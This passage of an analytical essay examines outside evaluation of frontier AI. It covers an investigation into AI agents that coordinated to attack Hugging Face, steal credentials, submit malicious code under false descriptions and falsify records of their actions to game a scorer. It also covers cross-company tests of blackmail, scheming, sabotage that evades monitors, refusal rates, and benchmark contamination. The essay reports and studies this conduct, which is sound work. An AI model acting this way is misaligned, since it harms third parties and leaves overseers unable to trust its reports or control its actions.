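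The end date, which excluded 19 July, also weakened the evidence about the week the investigators were supposed to study. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained powers that might have let them delete or rewrite messages. The investigators thought such tampering unlikely, but they had no records from 19 July to check.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running new tests on the model. They could not, for example, rerun the exercise with only solvable tasks, or give the agents an obvious way to report a problem to a human. They could still read what the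 model had done, but they had to infer the causes from the agents' written reasoning.

The investigators were always free to describe the scope and terms of their work in general terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and the two sides negotiated wording to mark the gaps. The published version opens with METR's usual redaction statement, which says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

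The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased many of the others. They mention that one agent seemed unsure whether its plan would work, but they could not quote the passage and did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some details of how it had trained the research model.

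Besides redacting, OpenAI commented on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators made changes in response, but readers can't tell which ones. The investigators' worry about deterring future invitations also affected some drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

As usual, METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits, or roughly $300 for each agent record they ended up with. OpenAI also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off cybersecurity filters that had interfered with the analysis. The investigators needed all of this to finish on time, so OpenAI controlled their tools as well as their evidence.

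### What two more visits changed

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. On each visit, they got more data or more time with the data. A transcript here is the full record of one agent's reasoning and actions.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
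| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million entries | A clearer view of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 chosen by a simpler rule, making about 1,300 in total | All 1.2 million entries | An account of the agents' large joint projects, and the discovery that some had falsified their records |

The 1.2 million entries came to just over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

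OpenAI had found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. They can show how the attack unfolded, but they are a poor guide to how common participation was, because an agent that used the message board and stayed out of the attack was less likely to be included. The later rule selected the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the main message board, which produced 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule doesn't depend on what an agent did after finding the board, so it can support a statement such as "700 of 1,200 joined the attack", and outsiders can see how it might go wrong.

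The investigators had asked for something like this much earlier. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed list of the data they would need to be confident they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without the data if they could state the limitation clearly. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to assemble the data.

During the second visit, the investigators sampled messages at random and looked for their authors among the 285 transcripts. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. In their draft of 7 August, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, it concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. On 12 August it invited the investigators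 back to examine a fuller set of transcripts.

The larger sample made the estimate more precise. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%, while 25% of 300 narrows the range to between 20% and 30%, before any allowance for missed authors. More importantly, the warning in the draft seems to have got OpenAI to provide data that the request had not. A company can easily turn down a private request for data, but it is more awkward to publish a report whose authors say they saw under a third of the evidence. The timing doesn't prove that this was OpenAI's reason, since its own investigation was still running and it may simply have found the time to collect the records.

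The extra access changed the account of what happened as well as its caveats. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had badly wrong when she started. She had expected a few agents, but there were 1,200. She had also assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce the answers. Most of them were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that their answers would pass as properly earned.

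Cotra adds that the investigators discovered the tampering only on their second-to-last day. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of what the agent had done. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. If OpenAI had stopped after two visits, the investigators would probably have missed the tampering.

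The investigators had also misread a word that kept appearing in the messages, taking it for a phase of some project. They learned from the fuller set, on the third visit, that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the other agents.

### How complete the records were

To test the final set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files. They had an AI analyst search all 1,300 or so transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had posted it, but not the action itself, mostly because the transcript broke off early or had lost a stretch of activity. It could not trace the last one. (The table in the appendix lists seven of these partial matches, so its rows add up to 101. The number of untraced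 messages is one either way.)

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. They give no margin of error, but it can be worked out from the 99 messages traced to an agent. The usual formula, ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 99% plus or minus 2 points, which runs past 100%, so it is unsuitable this close to the limit. The exact method finds the lowest true share p at which a result of 99 or better would still turn up 2.5% of the time:

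p¹⁰⁰ + 100p⁹⁹(1 − p) = 0.025

The solution is p ≈ 0.945, so the 95% interval runs from 94.5% to just under 100%. "Well over 95%" is the most likely reading, but the sample alone can't rule out a share slightly below 95%. If the share were 94.5%, agents whose transcripts the investigators never saw would have written about 3,400 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages. The same method applied to the 93 exact matches gives 86% to 97%, which fits the investigators' estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

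These margins account only for sampling error, not for any mistakes the AI analyst made in matching messages to authors, and they cover only the main board. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages the agents sent through the same internal service were on that board. The investigators thought this estimate was about right but did not check it carefully. Some agents also exchanged files on outside websites.

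The investigators needed OpenAI's help even to learn when each action happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

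### AI analysts from the same family

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. If they averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

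The investigators reported several problems with the analysis. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them, including one about agents evading automated security checks.

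The analysts also tended to take the agents' side. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's write-up did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the action. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

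Semafor treated the episode as a real-world test of the idea that people will be able to use AI to defend themselves against rogue AI, and judged that the idea fell short. That is a little harsh, because the investigators could not have covered this material in six days without the AI analysts. But they had no good way to check an analyst that might share the habits of the agents it was studying. They could have repeated a sample of the work with another developer's model. OpenAI would probably not send its model's raw reasoning to Anthropic, but it could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

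The analysts' sympathy makes some findings less reliable than others. The searches found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. A lenient analyst would report that even if it were false, so it deserves less confidence. The searches also found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Sympathy should make analysts keen to report good behaviour, so this finding is easier to believe.

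### OpenAI's parallel report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long and the investigators' report was 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's report covers much of what the outside investigators had agreed not to cover.

OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing facts in either document, which concern its slow response. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents set up the board they would use in the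 attack. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Unlike the outsiders, OpenAI could also examine the model's training. It found cases where training had rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model.

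OpenAI's records of earlier tests also helped. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is good evidence that impossible tasks helped set off the incident, and the outsiders could not have produced that evidence from their transcripts alone.

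*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's account, unlike the investigators' report, contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. Forlini points out that the account also omits the prompt the agents received. The investigators' scope included a question about it, but they answered with a summary, so the public still doesn't know the prompt's exact wording.

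The two accounts disagree on a couple of points, including the agents' main motive. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, while the investigators thought the agents mostly wanted information about the scorer. An AI analyst reviewed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that around 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer and around 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they thought the two motives often overlapped, so the disagreement may be one of emphasis.

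The disagreement about tampering is more serious because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitoring the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions had affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. But the investigators found falsified entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs or test runs, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators said so.

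OpenAI and the investigators might have caught this if they had read the drafts together. OpenAI saw the investigators' drafts from 1 August onwards, commented on several versions, and said it had drawn on their findings in its own analysis. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to question its account, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

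### Independence and precedent

Critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI decided which days and questions the investigation would cover, supplied the evidence and computing power, and could redact the result. It could also have ended the visits at any time or chosen not to invite anyone after the next incident. In return, it could tell the public that independent experts had looked into the matter.

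The investigators called the arrangement an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. It also reopened the arrangement twice when they said their evidence was incomplete, which suggests it was interested in more than appearances.

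Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different parts of the incident. METR and Redwood investigated what the agents did. They reached their own conclusions, published a different account of the agents' motive from OpenAI's, and reported the weaknesses of their work in more detail than any critic has. They did not investigate what OpenAI did, which OpenAI investigated itself. OpenAI says that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was there to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

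Some of OpenAI's claims about itself therefore still rest on its word. For example, it says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may well be true, and an outsider with the transcripts and the monitor could test it.

The value of the precedent also depends on which parts other companies copy. The most valuable part, the return visits, was not in the original agreement. Another developer could offer two days, a selected set of transcripts and a list of questions, and truthfully say that OpenAI had first offered the same. An accident investigator with legal powers could return without an invitation.

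Even a voluntary agreement could allow a better investigation without exposing more trade secrets. The investigators could choose the dates, or at least get the records they need to check that nobody altered the evidence. They could also write down the rule for selecting transcripts before the first visit, and read the company's account before the company publishes it.

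## Companies that test each other and own the tests

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had to use OpenAI's computing power and models to review the evidence. A rival developer would have its own. Its staff already test frontier models, and it can afford to run thousands of long tests. It can also run the same tests on its own models, which helps separate a fault in one model from a quirk of the test, since a quirk will often show up in both companies' models.

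In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed making cross-testing routine. According to EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*, he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and three or four leading Chinese companies to run their safety tests on one another's models, so that no company would evaluate only its own. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

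But a company profits when a rival's model looks bad, and companies that expect to test each other again have a reason to be lenient. A tester also learns the other model's weaknesses and could train a cheaper model on the answers it collects. Companies worry about leaks even from evaluators that sell no models. Reuters reported that in the October 2026 talks on embedded evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators can treat rivals as colluding if they share plans for unreleased products or agree on when to release them. Ehsan adds that if two dominant companies certified each other, they might shut out smaller ones without making anyone much safer.

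### The exchange of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) and OpenAI in its own report (OpenAI, 2025).

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
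|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Connection | Public API | Public API |
| Safeguards | OpenAI relaxed some filters outside the models | Anthropic relaxed some filters outside the models |
| Reasoning | Anthropic could not use tests that need the models' private reasoning | OpenAI usually switched reasoning on, and quoted passages of it |
| Main subjects | Misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |

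Apart from the relaxed filters, each company had much the same access as any paying customer. Neither saw the other's unreleased models, weights, training data or internal evaluation results, and neither tested the finished chat products, which have extra instructions and filters. Anthropic did not get the chain of thought, so it had less access than the lowest of the three Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues later proposed. Because the access was ordinary, the exchange tested what a rival's skill adds.

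Anthropic did most of its work with an AI auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude that invented situations and played the user in them. To score cooperation with misuse, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model scored them, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When the auditor gave them instructions that encouraged compliance, they helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make bombs and methamphetamine, and shop for nuclear materials. A plain request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but users had to give it more elaborate excuses. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional.

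Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. The detailed results support this more strongly for o3 than for o4-mini, which the section on the AI auditor lists among the models that did worse on many measures. o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so it did not compare their figures with those for other models.

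OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. On factual questions without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also ran each model 100 times on each of 13 simulated tasks designed to tempt it into scheming, and o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often on average.

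Both companies had designed their tests around their own models, which made the results harder to compare. Anthropic made the models call software tools in a text format it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. In Anthropic's sabotage test, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's at harming a task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic attributed most of that gap to its own set-up, which discarded the models' reasoning between turns. OpenAI and Apollo Research had developed almost all of the scheming tasks by looking for ones that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models failed. This should have favored Claude, but the two companies' models performed about equally well. The tasks may catch weaknesses that all such models share, or Claude might have done worse on tasks chosen because Claude failed them.

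The companies seem to have treated each other fairly. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and the automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, when the company could have published only the raw scores, which made its competitor look worse.

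But the companies had little to lose by being fair. The models had been on sale for some time, and each company saw the other's results before publication. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said had improved on several of the weaknesses, and Anthropic said much the same of Claude Opus 4.1. The commercial temptation to be unfair would be much stronger with a model about to launch.

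OpenAI said the exercise mostly confirmed its existing priorities, but it valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional behaviour, such as whistleblowing. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought companies could reach more people by publishing their tests for anyone to run.

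### The second agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the exercise. Earlier in 2026, their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement that would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a report by the technology news site The Information. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data.

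Accounts of what happened next differ. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as still under way in September. The headline of the original report in The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests the talks had ended without a deal. Ehsan, citing a second-hand summary, says the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons.

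Ehsan guesses that lawyers would dislike the liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, anyone harmed can show that the company knew. Musk said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". That liability could be an advantage of cross-testing, since it would make a warning hard to ignore, but the first company to accept such testing would take on a legal risk that its competitors avoided. A rule that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage. Ehsan writes for investors and offers no evidence that liability ended these talks.

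The two companies were still discussing safety together that month. OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three also planned a new standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

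### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Companies can warn each other about dangers without giving each other access to their models. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share such warnings, after the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In May 2026 the Forum listed its members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

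The agreement lets members share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of poisoning training data, and threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate a model and how. They can also share what they learn about dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking and autonomous action. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used the material to develop test data on biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and harmful uses.

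The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may use it to test its own model, block the attacks, or generate training examples that teach the model to resist them, but not for ordinary product development. These limits protect the sender's intellectual property and help keep the exchange within competition law, although a company would struggle to prove that a rival had broken them.

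The public sees almost nothing of this exchange. The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not describe them, say how many items members have shared, or name the companies that contributed most. Because the agreement is voluntary, a member could sign it and share very little. Musk's company and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum plans a pilot with other frontier companies, is exploring exchanges with governments, and wants to distribute some safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

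The Forum also argues that sharing a warning should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because such a duty would make companies share less. This worry is reasonable, and other industries have faced it too. The Forum wants minor incidents and near misses to go mainly through voluntary channels. But under this arrangement, six competitors could all know about a pattern of near misses while the regulator and the independent evaluators did not.

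#### The industry's view of outside testing

In August 2025, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic published their results, the Frontier Model Forum set out its members' position that third-party assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. They can confirm the company's own results, supply expertise or staff that it lacks, or check its safety claims by different methods. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did the last of these for each other.

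The Forum says that companies should choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders based on the risk, and that models far from a dangerous threshold may need only a targeted check. It also says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that companies should protect training data and weights. This is defensible as a security rule, but it lets the company decide what is necessary before the assessor has seen enough to disagree.

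The Forum acknowledges the limits of each method. Reviewing a company's documents shows how its safeguards should work, which may not be how they work under stress. Repeating a company's tests requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts, which companies may not be willing to share. Less convincingly, the Forum says that sufficiently independent teams inside a company can also carry out the open-ended tests it describes. Such a team may do excellent work, but outsiders would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the rest of the company.

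### FrontierMath

A developer can also have exclusive access to the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, after commissioning problems from independent mathematicians. Epoch did not name the funder in its paper. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 25% on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch updated the paper the same day to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

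The arrangement drew wide attention in January 2025, after the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set. That set was to contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would see only the questions.

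Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on LessWrong that the contract had limited what Epoch could say, but that Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. He also cited the held-out set as a way to verify results independently, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's shortform* that the set did not exist yet. So when OpenAI announced its score, outsiders could not check it on unseen problems, and they could not run o3 themselves because OpenAI had not released it.

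No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. One of its employees wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little time to do so, because work on the problems had started only around September. It had legitimate reasons to want the test, since a hard benchmark with unpublished answers is useful for measuring progress. The problem was that readers of the December announcement had no way to know they should ask how OpenAI was using the test.

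#### How seeing the answers changes a score

Suppose a benchmark has 300 problems, a developer can see the answers to 250, and its model can solve 40% of the problems without having seen the answers. The model would solve 100 of the 250 visible problems and 20 of the 50 held-out ones. If the visible answers leak into its training and it remembers a tenth of those for the 150 visible problems it would otherwise have missed, it solves 15 more. Its score on the visible problems rises to 46%, while its score on the held-out problems stays at 40%. An equally able rival without access would score 40% on both sets and look worse.

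Even if the developer kept a promise not to train on the problems, it could get the same result by choosing among versions of the model. Suppose it has 20 versions that can each solve 40% of the problems, and it announces whichever does best on the 250 visible ones. Chance alone gives each version's score a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6/250), or 3.1 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above 40%, which again gives about 46%.

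A held-out set helps against both distortions, but a set of 50 problems is too small to reveal them reliably. The uncertainty in the difference between the two scores is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/250 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.15.

A gap of less than about 15 points could therefore easily be chance, and the gap in the example is only six. If the model had remembered half of the answers it would have missed, it would have scored 70% on the visible problems, and the 30-point gap would have been obvious. Dividing the 300 problems evenly between visible and held-out sets would only lower the 15-point threshold to about 11. For small leaks, it is therefore better to report only the held-out score, which is less precise but isn't raised by the leak.

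Epoch left OpenAI's access in place, since OpenAI owned the problems. Under the terms it published, Epoch keeps the held-out solutions to itself and may test any company's model and publish the results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Besiroglu also promised that in future collaborations Epoch would try to tell contributors from the outset who was paying, who would see the data and what they would use it for. This would deal with the mathematicians' complaint. The held-out solutions matter more to readers of the scores, but they protect less than problems OpenAI had never seen, because a company that knows the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them.

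A private test set is hard to keep secret because the developer receives the questions whenever an evaluator runs the test through the developer's API. The abandoned agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic included a promise to keep no data, which would have covered this problem as well as the risk of one company copying the other's model. Without such a promise, an evaluator has to assume that a question is no longer secret once it has been used.

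## What exclusive access did to analysis in other fields

Researchers have not yet measured how an evaluation of a frontier model changes when one outsider has access to the model instead of several. There is better evidence from older fields, where official inquiries have reconstructed what happened when one intelligence service controlled a source, and economists have compared researchers and auditors who had access on different terms.

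### One holder and no second reading

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and they described mobile plants for making them. Investigators found neither after the invasion. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 Robb–Silberman report, found that the claim about mobile plants rested almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service held him and refused to let the Americans question him, saying he would not speak to them. The commission did not name the service, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identified it as Germany's.

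German officers interviewed Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA unit responsible saw itself as a conduit and did not try to check him, leaving that to the analysts who read the reports. They could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and it was both. The October estimate called him "credible", apparently meaning plausible, and attributed the claim about mobile plants to several sources. Three other people had mentioned such plants, but each had supplied only one report, and the DIA had already declared one of the three a fabricator.

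Even a short meeting with Curveball revealed things that the reports did not. In May 2000 a Defense Department employee working at the CIA met him to check his claim that he had been exposed to a biological agent. The Germans had said he spoke no English, but he spoke it very well. He also seemed badly hung over. The employee passed these concerns on informally, and CIA supervisors received them in an email on 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations.

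The Germans also gave different assessments in private and in public. In the autumn of 2002 their representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the German service would deny this officially to avoid embarrassment. In December the service again refused access to Curveball but agreed that the United States could use his information publicly if it protected him as a source. The service would not certify the material or release the original interview transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The officer who supervised the case later said that the Germans had always told the Americans the information was unproven, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*.

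Accounts differ on how far the warnings got inside the CIA. McLaughlin, then the agency's deputy director, said nobody came to him or the director after Powell's speech to say the material was unreliable. The WMD Commission was confident McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure he had heard the details. It found that criticism of Curveball became milder as it went up the chain of command and when people put it in writing.

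Other countries' intelligence services also received Curveball's reporting, and at a 2001 meeting all the services present judged its core reliable. Their agreement added little evidence, because they were mostly judging the same second-hand account. Satellite pictures were a better check, and they showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile plants used. American analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

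The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the wall, and the agency concluded that he had made up his story. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq when the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed supposedly happened.

The commission put most of the blame on analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq, which led them to accept thin evidence and explain away the wall. It faulted the DIA unit for not trying to check Curveball, since intelligence officers can often learn something about the reliability of a source they cannot meet. It also said CIA leaders should have pushed harder for access, even if that significantly damaged their relations with the Germans.

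AI developers have less excuse than Curveball's handlers did for refusing a second evaluation. Curveball was one man, and his handlers could say he would not cooperate. A developer can give several evaluators separate copies of a model, so their questions will not interfere with one another. It may still refuse to protect secrets, but it can't say the model is unavailable.

Summaries of internal test results carry the same danger as the DIA reports. A summary can be detailed and consistent even when the evidence behind it is poor, and having several evaluators read it doesn't add independent checks of that evidence. Late access may also be less useful in AI. The CIA could ask Curveball in 2004 about what he had said in 2000, but an evaluator who arrives a few months late may find that the developer has replaced the model. To make late evaluation possible, the developer would need to keep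 the old version and the records of its behaviour.

#### Odd days and even days

Two organisations with the same access can also fail to check each other's work if they divide the material between them. Before the Second World War, US Army and Navy codebreakers both worked on Japanese diplomatic messages. Parker's *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (1994) describes a rivalry in which each service tried to intercept and read as much as possible to get the credit.

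*A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (Benson, 1997) describes an unwritten agreement reached in 1940 between General Joseph Mauborgne of the Army and Admiral Leigh Noyes of the Navy. The Army would decode and translate Japanese diplomatic messages on even days of the month and the Navy on odd days. This caused trouble because a message sent on one day might reach the codebreakers on the next, so the services eventually used the date in the Japanese sender's own numbering system.

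The starting date is uncertain. Benson thinks the agreement may date from August 1940 and was certainly in place by the end of that year. NSA's *Army and Navy Get Their Act Together* (2021) dates the daily split to October 1941, when the growing number of messages was making it hard to translate them in time. By that account, the services had already been delivering the translations to the president and other readers in alternating months since January 1941.

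The split meant that the president would not receive two conflicting translations of the same message. It also meant that readers could not see where translators disagreed, which can be a sign that a passage is doubtful. None of the three histories measures how many errors a second translation would have caught.

The clearer harm was to staffing, because both services still needed people who could break the diplomatic codes and read Japanese. According to Parker's chapter *Cryptologic Challenge*, the split did not relieve the Navy's workload. Laurance Safford, who ran the Navy's codebreaking section, had suggested in July 1940 that the Navy might let the Army have all the Japanese diplomatic systems if the services couldn't agree on his preferred plan. The Army had room for the work because its stations could seldom hear the Japanese army's low-powered radios.

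Meanwhile, the Navy had few people to spare for JN-25, the Japanese fleet's main code. In December 1940 only two to five of its 36 codebreakers in Washington worked on it. By November 1941 the Japanese were sending 7,000 messages a month in the code, and the Americans could not read them in time to use them. The unread messages contained details of the force that was about to attack Pearl Harbor. Parker thinks reading them would probably have changed the early course of the war.

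That had larger causes than the calendar rule. The Japanese had replaced the code in December 1940, which undid much of the Navy's progress. NSA also notes that political leaders read the diplomatic messages keenly, so Washington gave those messages priority. But the rule kept both services working on diplomatic traffic, which made it harder to move people to the naval code.

The arrangement ended in 1942, when the Navy left diplomatic traffic to the Army and concentrated on naval codes. That July, President Roosevelt ordered two civilian agencies to stop their own codebreaking, at the request of the Army and Navy chiefs, who were worried about leaks.

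Codebreakers could copy an intercepted message as easily as a developer can copy a model, but they were short of skilled people. AI evaluators have the same shortage, so they still need to divide the work even though they can test copies in parallel. The codebreakers' 1942 division by subject is a better guide than their 1940 division by date. If two governments took alternate models, each would need a full set of experts, and neither could compare one model with the next. If one led on biological weapons and the other on hacking, each could build up knowledge across models, and both could still test whatever worried them most.

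### What researchers lose without access

The intelligence cases have no comparison group, so it is impossible to say how much better the analysis would have been with wider access. Economists have estimated the effect of wider access in science. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the private company Celera and the public Human Genome Project were both sequencing the human genome. They used different methods, and Celera reached some genes before the public project. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared what happened afterwards to the genes Celera reached first and to the others.

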